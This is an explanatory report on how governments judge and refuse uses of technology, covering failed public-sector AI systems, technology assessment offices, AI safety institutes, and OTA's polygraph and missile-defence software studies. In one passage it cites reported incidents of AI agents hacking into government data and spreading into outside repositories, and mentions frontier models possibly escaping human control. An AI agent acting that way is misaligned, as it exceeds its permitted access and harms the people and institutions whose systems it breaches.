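# State technical capacity to judge which AI uses should not go ahead

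## What it takes for a government to refuse a use of technology

Government agencies use technical systems to sort, score and decide about people. Benefits offices use software to look for fraudulent claims, police forces match faces against lists of suspects, and child protection services rank reports of abuse by predicted risk. Some of these uses should not go ahead, and the agency that wants the system is often a poor judge of which. Who else in the state can tell that a use should not go ahead, and who can act on that judgment?

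The officials who can judge whether a use of technology should go ahead often work in different offices from those who can stop it. Negative advice is a public body's advice that a use should not start, should stop or should wait for evidence. Power to stop is the legal or budgetary authority to prevent or end the use. A scientist may give excellent negative advice without having the power to stop anything, and a minister with that power may have no competent adviser.

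Michigan's unemployment agency ran an automated fraud detector called MIDAS from 2013 to 2015. It wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases, and the people accused had to prove their own innocence. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and was cleared by the state only two years later.

### Three reasons for refusal

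Governments most often refuse a use of technology because they doubt that it works. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Doubts inside government about effectiveness contributed to 31 of those decisions, and officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to 13.

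The issue here is validity, meaning whether a test or model measures or predicts what its users say it does. Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some products had engineering faults, some failed when conditions changed after launch, and some never had the abilities their vendors advertised. The worst cases are impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face, which no improved version could do. They argue for asking whether a product works before asking whether it is ethical, because people can weigh its harms against its benefits only if it has benefits.

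Judging validity takes statisticians and subject experts. They need both the error figures and the base rate (how common the thing being tested for is among the people tested), because even a fairly accurate test for something rare will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Raji and colleagues concede that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophy and may need support from evidence of actual failure. But even that evidence may not stop a project. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

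A system can also work and still break the law or treat people unfairly. A model that learns from old administrative records can reproduce discrimination, or concentrate its errors on groups who already have trouble reaching public services. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats this as a familiar problem of public law in a new form. Other defects lie in the procedure around the model. In Michigan, and in Australia's "robodebt" scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, officials put the burden of proof on the people the software flagged, which an accuracy figure would not show. Finding these defects takes lawyers who know administrative, discrimination and data protection law, and analysts who can break down error rates by group for them. Lawyers on their own can overlook whether a tool is valid. Raji and colleagues point out that audits of hiring tools mostly check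 that protected groups pass at nearly the same rate as everyone else, and rarely test whether the tool predicts anything. A tool that picked candidates at random would pass an audit that checked only pass rates.

Some systems could do great harm because they work well. This is the usual worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, or might escape human control. Judging these risks takes specialists who can attack a system themselves, including security researchers, biologists and chemists. Some of the knowledge is secret, which is why the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reserves national security testing for governments. The evidence also differs from what a court sees in a case about wrongful debts, because a tester has to infer from an experiment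 what somebody might do later. In 2022 Raji and colleagues thought the fear of losing control of AI was extremely premature, but later events have undermined that judgement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into government data and swarmed into outside repositories.

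Kalkar and colleagues also argue that an evaluation should cover a defined use of a model. The same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the screening may need an outside check. Evaluating by use works well for questions of validity and law, which depend on whom the agency scores and why. It works less well for judging danger, because a model that can help build a weapon has that ability in every use.

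### Who gives the advice

A technology assessment office is a public body, often serving a parliament, that studies the effects and soundness of a technology before or during its use. The model is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 after members had complained for a decade that they depended on the executive's experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes several such speeches, including one in which Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". OTA worked for the committees of Congress, usually by writing long studies, and produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents in its lifetime. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it relied on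 other people's data and on outside experts. Its founders meant it to do more than reject technologies. *The Genie in the Bottle*, a commentary on the new law published by Resources, called technology assessment a throttle as well as a brake, since it could also bring forward useful inventions that the market neglected.

European parliaments took up the idea. In 1990 the British, French, German and European Parliament offices founded a network, EPTA, with the Dutch Rathenau Institute and the Danish Board of Technology, according to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*. EPTA now lists 14 full members. Some are committees of members of parliament, some are units of the parliamentary staff and some are independent institutes, according to EPTA's *Organisational rules*.

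A chief scientific adviser is a senior scientist who advises a government, minister or department on evidence. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman as the first for the whole UK government in 1966, though individual ministers had scientists advising them before then. The government-wide adviser reports to the prime minister and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and no statute defines the role, according to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*. Most ministries have their own adviser. Advisers mostly advise ministers and officials directly, and the public never sees much of that advice. They also oversee their departments' expert committees. The UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* describes the job as an "independent challenge function".

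AI safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three do technical work inside government, deal only with the safety of advanced AI, and have no regulatory powers. Their evaluations are mainly for their own governments. Testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model and record how far they get, preferably before the company releases it (pre-deployment testing). The UK government wrote at the start that its institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. The international network of these institutes, which has ten members, has also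 dropped "safety" from its name. Its first best practice guidance document, summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), advises outside evaluators on how to run tests.

Auditors, inspectors general, privacy commissioners and standing expert committees do similar work under other titles. Critical reviews by government bodies contributed to 12 of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues counted. The reviewers included Poland's audit office, Canada's privacy commissioner and inspectors general in the United States.

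### Where a refusal takes effect

Refusing a technology costs an agency least before it buys anything, but that is also when it has the least evidence. Procurement rules can help by requiring vendors to prove performance before they can sell to the state. One interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of UK public bodies, recommended the "AI pre-procurement checklist" for British councils. A stricter rule, the evidence gate, bars anyone from using a technology until specified evidence exists. Redden and colleagues found only three systems that stopped during development. The true number is probably much higher, because early refusals leave few traces and the team worked from press reports, official documents and tips from experts.

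Nine more systems ended after a pilot. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, during its trial, and the review informed the decision not to adopt it. A pilot protects people only if somebody has decided beforehand what result would end it. France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises testers to establish first which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what findings would change the next step.

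Of the 61 cancelled systems, 31 were stopped only after agencies had started using them. By then an audit can examine real outcomes, but the errors have already affected people. Critical press coverage was a factor in 17 of these late cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge was a factor in 18.

Courts and regulators can halt a use, but they are slow. Every case in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) that ended through executive or judicial enforcement took significantly longer than the rest, sometimes several years. Australia's robodebt scheme ran for nearly four years. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, began in 2014, and a court ruled only in 2020 that it violated human rights. Regulators can also get a use stopped without a final order. Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to police, told Canadian privacy authorities during their joint investigation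 that it would stop offering the service in Canada. Redden and colleagues count 19 cancellations under legal action, but nine of those were bans passed by city councils, so the figure overstates the role of the courts.

A ban by statute or city ordinance applies to every agency it covers at once. Redden and colleagues recorded 18 pre-emptive bans and moratoria, many of them on facial recognition and often after years of campaigning. Some may not have been truly pre-emptive, because police in several of those places could already have tried facial recognition through Clearview.

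With AI, a decision at any of these points can go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding covers one version of a system in one setting, and that evaluators should reassess it when the developer updates the model or the agency changes the use. A refusal is limited in the same way, because the vendor can return with a new version.

### Independence, retained expertise and effect

Bodies as different as a parliamentary office and a laboratory that tests AI models can be compared by whether they were independent, whether they kept their experts, and whether their advice had an effect.

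The independence of a government's technical experts can be judged by who appoints them, who pays them and whether they may publish. They are always independent of a particular person or institution, not of everyone. The board of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. It appointed the director for six years but could remove him sooner, and it could withhold a study from the public only on grounds listed in law. These rules protected the office from the president and from either party acting alone, but not from Congress, which funded it.

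The chief scientific advisers in British government departments usually come from outside the civil service and stay three to five years. But the permanent secretary who runs the department discusses their salary and objectives with the government's chief scientific adviser, and under the guidance, they should raise concerns through internal channels. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) allows members of outside scientific committees to publish their research and speak to the press, even when their advice contradicts policy. The principles do not cover departmental chief scientific advisers, who therefore have a weaker claim to speak in public, although they work more closely with ministers.

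Control over access is a further sign to look for in AI testers. Congress obliged federal departments to give OTA the information it asked for. AISI has no such right over AI companies and depends on their cooperation for access, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. Kalkar and colleagues write that when the developer controls access, it also tends to largely decide what evaluators test, how long they get and what they may release. Public reporting on government-led assessments is also uncommon and limited, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

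Pay, turnover and whether the body survives at all are signs of how well it retains expertise. Technology companies can often offer substantially higher salaries than British councils, and *Fault Lines* identifies hiring for skills instead of formal qualifications as one way around the competition. Vacancies are easy to check. In 2026, the UK government's *Chief Scientific Advisers* page listed interim advisers at the justice and housing ministries, and some departments had no adviser. Funding is another sign. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had substantially less money.

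A body can also lose its staff but still exist in law, as OTA did when Congress stopped funding it in 1995 and left its statute in force. Milder changes can be disruptive too. When the UK government reorganised its ministries in 2026, it assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, and the Institute for Government warned that moving responsibilities would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus.

The effect of advice is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing both that the use stopped and that the advice was the cause. Owners chose to end most of the systems in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, but relatively few explained why in public. Some would have ended without any advice, since agencies also give up on AI that they cannot fit to their routines and legal duties (*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, 2026). The best evidence is a decision-maker who cites the advice,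 or a reversal soon after the advice, with no lawsuit or scandal in between. Britain's 2010 principles can also provide useful evidence, because they ask ministers to explain publicly any decision that goes against scientific advice.

Cancellations also tend to have more than one cause. Redden and colleagues allowed several causes for each cancelled system and counted 147 across 61 systems, an average of more than two each. In almost every case where a government body had published a critical review, there was also critical press coverage, so it is difficult to say whether the agency was responding to the review or the press.

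## The US Office of Technology Assessment and the lie detector, 1983–1988

In February 1983, two members of the House of Representatives asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether the scientific evidence supported the polygraph, or "lie detector". Federal agencies had used it for decades to question suspects, and the Defense Department now wanted to use it on employees who were not suspected of anything. OTA's answer depended on the difference between those two uses.

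### How a polygraph examination works

A polygraph records signs of bodily arousal while a person answers questions. Tubes around the chest and abdomen measure breathing, a cuff on the upper arm measures blood pressure, and electrodes on the fingertips measure sweat. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) explains that no known bodily response occurs only when people lie. The examiner therefore has to infer deception by comparing a person's reactions to different questions.

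An examination usually takes one to three hours, including a pretest interview of 20 to 90 minutes in which the examiner asks about the subject's background and tries to convince the subject that the machine will expose any lie. Some examiners add a demonstration in which the subject picks a card and the examiner names it from the chart. The most widely accepted theory is that the polygraph detects the fear of getting caught, so it depends on liars believing in it. The examiner then asks a set of questions over a few minutes, pausing for 15 to 20 seconds between questions, and may repeat the set three or four times.

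Police investigating a theft might ask a suspect, "Did you take $750 from Jones' office?" They compare the suspect's reaction with their reaction to a control question about their past, such as "Before age 18, did you ever take anything of value?" The theory is that an innocent person will worry more about the control question, because almost everyone has something in their past to hide, and the thief will worry more about the $750.

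Screening has no specific event to ask about. Examiners ask job applicants or staff broad questions, such as whether they have ever had unauthorised contact with a foreign agent, and mix in trivial ones, such as whether today is Tuesday. Honest people can tell which questions matter, and may react more strongly to them just for that reason. They may also not know the true answer. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the research arm of the US National Academies, points out that people can believe they are lying when their answer is factually correct. Testing job applicants adds more uncertainty, because the agency has to predict future spying from past behaviour that may be quite different, such as drug use.

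### The request to the Office of Technology Assessment

Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, wanted OTA to review the research on polygraphs. The committee had investigated polygraphs in 1965 and 1976, and both times found no adequate evidence that they worked. Federal agencies gave about 20,000 examinations in 1963 and about 7,000 in 1973, but the number had risen to about 23,000 by 1982. Almost half of these took place at the National Security Agency (NSA). Only the NSA and the CIA did much screening. At the other agencies, more than 90% of tests were part of criminal investigations.

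The Defense Department had proposed in 1982 to use the polygraph in deciding who could see highly classified information, and to retest those people at irregular intervals. In March 1983, five weeks after the request to OTA, President Reagan signed a directive on leaks of classified information. It required agencies to change their rules so that they could order employees to take a polygraph test in a leak investigation and penalise those who refused. In October, the Justice Department announced that any agency could use the polygraph to screen staff with access to highly classified information.

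Estimates of how many people the Defense plan would affect differed widely. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983) counted about 2.4 million Defense employees with security clearances, plus 1.3 million who worked for contractors. A U.S. Department of Justice memo, *President Reagan Signed National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD-84)* (1984), put the maximum at about 100,000 people in the Defense Department, because the plan covered only special programmes.

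Brooks and Horton asked OTA only about scientific validity, so it left aside privacy, ethics, constitutional law and whether the tests helped investigators in other ways. Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Boston University, was the principal investigator. His team analysed earlier reviews and individual studies, and surveyed federal agencies about how they used the polygraph and what research they had done or planned.

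OTA also appointed an advisory panel of 12 people, including psychologists, a physician, a trade union official and the president of a private polygraph company. Those who supplied information or commented on drafts included the FBI, the NSA, the CIA, polygraph examiners and a civil liberties group. OTA took sole responsibility for the result, so the agencies could correct its mistakes but not veto its conclusions.

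### Accuracy in investigations and in screening

OTA's *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of its study, compares six earlier reviews, whose average accuracy rates ranged from 64% to 98%. Those reviews had not distinguished between the different uses of the polygraph, so OTA examined each use separately. For criminal investigations, it found 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards, all using control questions. Ten were field studies of real examinations, and 14 were simulations, mostly with college students.

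| Result | Field studies: range (average) | Simulations: range (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people correctly identified | 70.6–98.6% (86.3%) | 35.4–100% (63.7%) |
| Innocent people correctly identified | 12.5–94.1% (76%) | 32–91% (57.9%) |
| Innocent people found deceptive | 0–75% (19.1%) | 2–50.7% (14.1%) |
| Guilty people found truthful | 0–29.4% (10.2%) | 0–28.7% (10.4%) |

The rest of the results were inconclusive. OTA counted these against the test because it had neither caught the guilty person nor cleared the innocent one. Leaving out the inconclusive results would have raised the accuracy figures.

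The field studies look better than the simulations, but some have a serious weakness because they relied on confessions to establish who was guilty. A suspect who hears that he has failed the test may confess, and his case then counts as a success for the polygraph. An innocent man who fails and never confesses may not appear in the study. OTA concluded that in criminal investigations the polygraph detected deception better than chance, but with error rates "that could be considered significant".

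OTA was still revising its figures when Congress began to use them. The House committee's November report cites an October draft covering 28 studies, in which correct detection of guilty people ranged from 17% to 100%. The final version covers 24 studies and has a range that starts at about 35%, but it reaches the same conclusion.

OTA found only four relevant studies of screening, and none assessed validity for the government's intended purposes. A 1975 study showed that different examiners read the charts in much the same way, but this agreement does not show that their readings were correct. A 1981 experiment detected 75% of deceptive answers, but the subjects were students and the questions had nothing to do with national security. In a 1980 survey, an intelligence committee rated the polygraph the most productive method of background investigation. OTA classed this as a study of usefulness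 rather than validity, because nobody had independently verified the cases.

OTA concluded that the evidence did not establish that polygraph screening was valid. It did not conclude that screening fails, but it gave reasons to expect screening to do worse than studies of criminal investigations suggested. Spies could train to beat the test with small movements or drugs. Accurate results also depend on the subject's cooperation, which the government's planned penalties for refusal might undermine.

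### The base-rate problem

OTA's other reason was that when few people are guilty, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people. If one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the polygraph is right 95% of the time, testing all 1,000 would flag the leaker and about 50 innocent people. If it were right 99% of the time, it would still flag about ten innocent people.

The National Research Council made the same point in more detail two decades later, after Congress had closed OTA. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The agency must then choose a threshold for how strong a reaction counts as failing.

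| Result | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 (16%) | 39 of 9,990 (0.4%) |
| Everyone who fails | 8 + 1,598 = 1,606 | 2 + 39 = 41 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5% | 2 ÷ 41 = 4.9% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

With the sensitive threshold, investigators have to look into about 200 people for every spy they find. The strict threshold clears nearly all the loyal staff, but eight of the ten spies also pass. It classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, fewer than the 99.9% an agency would get right by trusting everybody without a test.

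The same calculation shows why the polygraph can be of some use to the police. Let *p* be the base rate of guilt among those tested, *s* the share of guilty people who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail. The chance that someone who fails is guilty is then *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which reaches one half when *p* = *f* ÷ (*s* + *f*). At the sensitive threshold, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so more than one employee in six would have to be a spy for a failed test to make guilt more likely than not. When detectives have narrowed a theft to two or three suspects, the base rate is already at least one in three.

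The National Research Council called the evidence on security uses of the polygraph "scanty and scientifically weak". It went further than OTA had in 1983, concluding that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees. Doctors also screen for disease with imperfect tests, but the council noted that when the disease is very rare, they have either a far more accurate test than the polygraph or a better one to follow it up, and polygraph examiners have neither. The council said that if agencies used the polygraph anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee.

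### Congress and the White House, 1983–1985

OTA's director, John Gibbons, presented the findings to a House subcommittee on 19 October 1983. The next month, the full committee recommended that the Defense Department drop its plan and that Reagan rescind the polygraph section of his directive. Five Republicans, including Horton, wrote that OTA's evidence had persuaded them that the polygraph was of "highly dubious value" when employees were coerced or investigators had no clear target.

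Six other Republicans dissented. They argued that studies consistently found the polygraph could detect deception to a statistically significant degree, and that a policy good enough for the CIA and the NSA was good enough for other people with access to the same secrets. The second argument was awkward for the majority, whose findings expressly excluded those two agencies.

OTA's study cannot have caused Congress to delay the Defense plan, because Brooks won the moratorium, which ran until April 1984, three months before OTA presented its results, in July 1983. Reagan suspended the polygraph section of his directive in February 1984. The Wall Street Journal's *President Delays Polygraph Order Aimed at Leaks* (1984) reported that officials feared damage to his image and a fight with Congress in an election year. Civil libertarians objected even more strongly to another part of the directive,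 which would have made officials submit their writings to censors for life. The Justice Department's memo for the internal debate included OTA's accuracy figures, but politics seems to have been the more direct cause of the suspension.

The Defense Department, meanwhile, was screening more people by polygraph. The General Accounting Office's *Polygraph and Prepublication Review Policies of Federal Agencies* (1984) reports 45 tests for access to classified material in 1981, 1,176 in 1982 and 3,105 in 1983. About 3,000 of the 1983 tests were part of an Air Force trial. The department planned to hire 50 more examiners, enough for another 10,000 screening tests a year. A 1984 bill would have allowed agencies other than the CIA and the NSA to test employees only in investigations of serious crimes (American Polygraph Association 1984), but it did not become law.

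Reagan tried again in November 1985 with a secret order requiring lie detector tests for thousands of officials who saw classified documents. After the press revealed the order, his secretary of state, George Shultz, threatened to resign if he had to take a test. Reagan then revised the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Says Reagan Was 'Fully Aware' of Lie Test Scope*.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

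The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests* reported an OTA estimate that private employers gave 90% of the 2 million lie detector tests in 1987. Many of these tests were short. Even the lawyer F. Lee Bailey, a prominent advocate of the polygraph, told senators that a 15-minute test at work did not deserve to be called an examination.

In April 1986 the Senate labour committee held a hearing on a bill to ban private employers from using lie detectors. The bill's sponsors, committee chairman Orrin Hatch, a Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, also sat on OTA's board. Hatch quoted OTA's conclusion on screening in his opening statement, and Kennedy said that OTA's work had impressed the bill's supporters (Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, *Polygraph Protection Act of 1985*, 1986). Saxe also testified. Hatch described workers who had lost their jobs, including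 Mary Braxton, who was fired over a 15-minute test and later won $21,000 in court.

The bill ran out of time, and Hatch and Kennedy introduced a new version in December 1987. The House had already passed a bill that exempted particular industries. The senators' bill instead divided tests by validity. It would ban screening and allow tests about a specific loss under strict conditions. *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the report of their Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, quotes OTA's conclusion in support. Bankers, restaurant owners, retailers and railroads that had opposed the House bill endorsed this one, probably in part because they could still test suspected thieves.

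The Senate passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act by 69 votes to 27 in March 1988. The House approved the final text by 251 to 120, and the act became law on 27 June.

The Act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one. An employer may ask a worker to take a polygraph test during an investigation of theft or similar harm to the business, but may not dismiss the worker on the result alone. Under the Senate's version, the worker must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion. Companies may also test applicants for jobs as security guards or jobs that involve handling controlled drugs. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the Act would eliminate 85% of tests. The Senate committee had attributed the same share to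 screening, so the estimate is better read as a forecast than as a measured effect.

The largest exemption lets federal, state and local agencies test their own staff, and lets the intelligence and defence agencies test many of their contractors' staff. The Senate committee reasoned that the Constitution already protected public employees, and cited a Texas ruling against a state agency that had used the polygraph. That argument concerns employees' rights, not the polygraph's accuracy. OTA had examined federal screening because the government wanted to expand it, but Congress applied OTA's findings to shops and banks and exempted federal agencies.

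OTA probably influenced the form of the Act more than the decision to have one. The distinction between screening and investigating a specific loss came from OTA, and the sponsors cited OTA for it. But members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on private polygraph testing since the early 1970s, and the committee had other evidence. The American Medical Association testified against the tests, and trade unions and civil liberties groups lobbied for the ban. Senators also found that businesses in states that already banned the polygraph suffered no apparent disadvantage. Estimates of the harm were much less reliable. Hatch said in 1986 that at least 50,000 people a year were wrongly branded as liars, while the 1988 report cites a witness who put the minimum at 400,000.

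### The reply from examiners and security agencies

Polygraph examiners reply that critics underrate the test. The American Polygraph Association, their largest professional body, counts 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy rates of 80% to 98%, according to Cumming (2007), in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The association concedes that most of these projects studied specific events, but argues that screening uses the same physiological measures and should be about as accurate. It blames the shortage of screening research on a lack of funding. Even if screening were that accurate, the base-rate problem would remain, because the council's example already assumes a better test than the evidence supports.

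The security agencies reply, more persuasively, that they use the polygraph mainly to get people to talk. The NSA told OTA that its security staff cared most about what people disclosed before and after the recorded questions. It also claimed a very low rate of false positives and said it never relied on the result alone. The CIA said it had classified research supporting its tests. OTA did not review this research and could not confirm or refute the CIA's claim, even though the law obliged federal agencies to give OTA information.

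The National Research Council accepted part of this case. It thought screening probably deterred some security violations and prompted some admissions, because people believed the machine worked. In 1983 testimony, John Beary, a former senior health official at the Defense Department, compared such admissions to a placebo response and said that innocent people lost their careers in the process. He also warned that a spy who passed would be safer than before, because managers would stop watching him.

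### The Energy Department's retreat, and screening today

The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening about 800 people with lie detectors in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the laboratories. That autumn, Congress raised the number subject to testing to 13,000. Many laboratory scientists objected that the test was unscientific. In 2001, Congress told the department to design a new programme that balanced the National Academies' doubts about accuracy against the need to protect secrets.

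The council published its findings in October 2002, but the department took four years to change its policy. Some members of Congress criticised its first attempt, and it proposed another in January 2005. Under the final rule of October 2006, it stopped testing applicants and employees without a specific cause, and said that this brought it closer to the council's recommendations. Causes included foreign connections found in a security review, a particular incident under investigation, a request from another agency and random selection for a security review, so the department still screened some people whom nobody suspected. The number of employees subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

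Other federal agencies did not have to follow, because the 1988 Act still does not cover government employers, as the American Polygraph Association's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act (EPPA)* explains, and the National Research Council could only advise. It is hard to establish how much screening goes on today because the public counts are old. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) found at least 20 federal polygraph programmes with more than 500 examiners, and reported that 62% of US police departments tested job applicants, up from 19% in 1964.

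## Missile-defence software and the abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment

While its researchers were still studying the polygraph, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began assessing a much larger military project. In a televised speech in March 1983, President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars" because some of its weapons would orbit the Earth. OTA published three main studies of missile defence between 1984 and 1988, which angered many Republicans. In 1995 a Republican Congress closed the office.

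### How the office worked

Only a committee chair, OTA's board of senators and representatives, or the director after consulting the board could start a full assessment. The board's chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate. OTA also had an advisory council of ten members of the public and the heads of two other congressional agencies. Emilio Daddario, who had proposed OTA in Congress and became its first director, later admitted that the council's role was "ill-defined".

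Warner (1984) reported in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, that the office completed 15 to 20 full reports a year. Each took one to two years and cost about $500,000. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, trade unions and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the work, and as many as 100 outsiders might review the draft. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, and then the director and the board had to approve the report.

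OTA's reports set out options without recommending one. This made them easier for both parties to use, but it meant that OTA rarely told Congress explicitly to stop something. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that many members of Congress want advisers to give them a reliable account of the pros and cons, not tell them what to do.

Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 from 1985, and the office hired contractors for specialist work. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service.

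Some arguments about OTA's independence continued despite the board. Marjorie Holt, a Republican representative, resigned from it in 1977, complaining that Edward Kennedy dominated the office. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set his own agenda and lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, kept to what committees asked for, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. But OTA's staff often suggested the studies that committees then requested, and the board approved most proposals without much discussion.

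### The 1984 paper on beam weapons

OTA expected Congress to ask about missile defence, so in 1983 it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, to study weapons that would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked for his findings in time for a hearing in April 1984. OTA published them as a background paper, Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). The board did not have to approve background papers, or the money for this one, which was $300 below the director's $30,000 spending limit.

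Carter concluded that a successful defence using beam weapons was too unlikely to be a basis for public expectations or government policy. Gibbons read long passages of the paper to the senators. The Defense Department formally asked OTA to withdraw it, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions".

Experts from the SDI office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed Carter's technical claims. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, and OTA kept it in print. Neither set of experts was clearly neutral. The SDI office was defending its own programme. Gibbons had already endorsed the paper when he chose the reviewers, and Warner described the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence.

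The department's supporters had a better case on secrecy. Carter held high security clearances, and scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had briefed him on a secret X-ray laser. He and an OTA manager showed a draft to an Army official, who warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. OTA then published the paper without asking the SDI office for clearance, and apparently without asking the Energy Department. Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI replied that it needed a request from OTA's board or one of the affected agencies. OTA and the Pentagon then began drafting a joint clearance procedure.

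Warner conceded that OTA's quality controls seemed as careful as other congressional agencies' controls. His main complaint was that Carter's paper had bypassed those controls, yet politicians and journalists treated one consultant's conclusions as OTA's official view. OTA's advisory council also told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the paper.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published its full assessment in 1985. It listed Carter and Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T Bell Labs, among the members of its advisory panel. OTA put the proposed weapons in the context of nuclear policy but could not examine them in much technical detail, because the SDI office had not yet settled on a design. Congress then ordered a closer study and specifically asked whether anyone could write the software.

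### Why the software might fail in its first battle

The result was the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988). Its 18 advisers included executives from the arms companies Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the weapons laboratories, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy. The SDI office's chief scientist attended as an observer.

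By then, the SDI office had designed a first phase. Hundreds of satellites would carry small rockets to ram Soviet missiles as they rose, and rockets on the ground would intercept some of the warheads that got through. OTA thought that the United States might be able to deploy this system between 1995 and 2000 if everything went extraordinarily well, and that it would destroy between a few and a modest fraction of the attacking warheads.

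Battle-management software would connect the sensors to the weapons. It would have to track several hundred thousand objects at once, pick out thousands of targets, and choose a weapon and a firing time for each, with "little or no human intervention". People would set the alert level and switch the system on, but the battle would then move too fast for them to intervene. OTA pointed out that people trust autopilots and nuclear power stations partly because a human operator can step in.

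OTA concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first, and presumably only, time the system was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, and a significant probability as one large enough to take seriously. It did not estimate the probability because engineers had no accepted way to measure the dependability of such software.

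One problem was that programmers cannot test everything. OTA cited a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore about a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. If each number can be positive or negative, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible sums. Checking one per second would take about 1.3 billion years.

Mathematical proof would not solve this. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. A missile-defence specification would have to anticipate Soviet tactics that no American had seen.

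Simulated battles would help, but engineers normally check a simulation against real events. They had no data on a mass missile launch, on sensors working among nuclear explosions, or on the countermeasures an enemy would choose. Tests of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, had used only one or two incoming missiles at a time.

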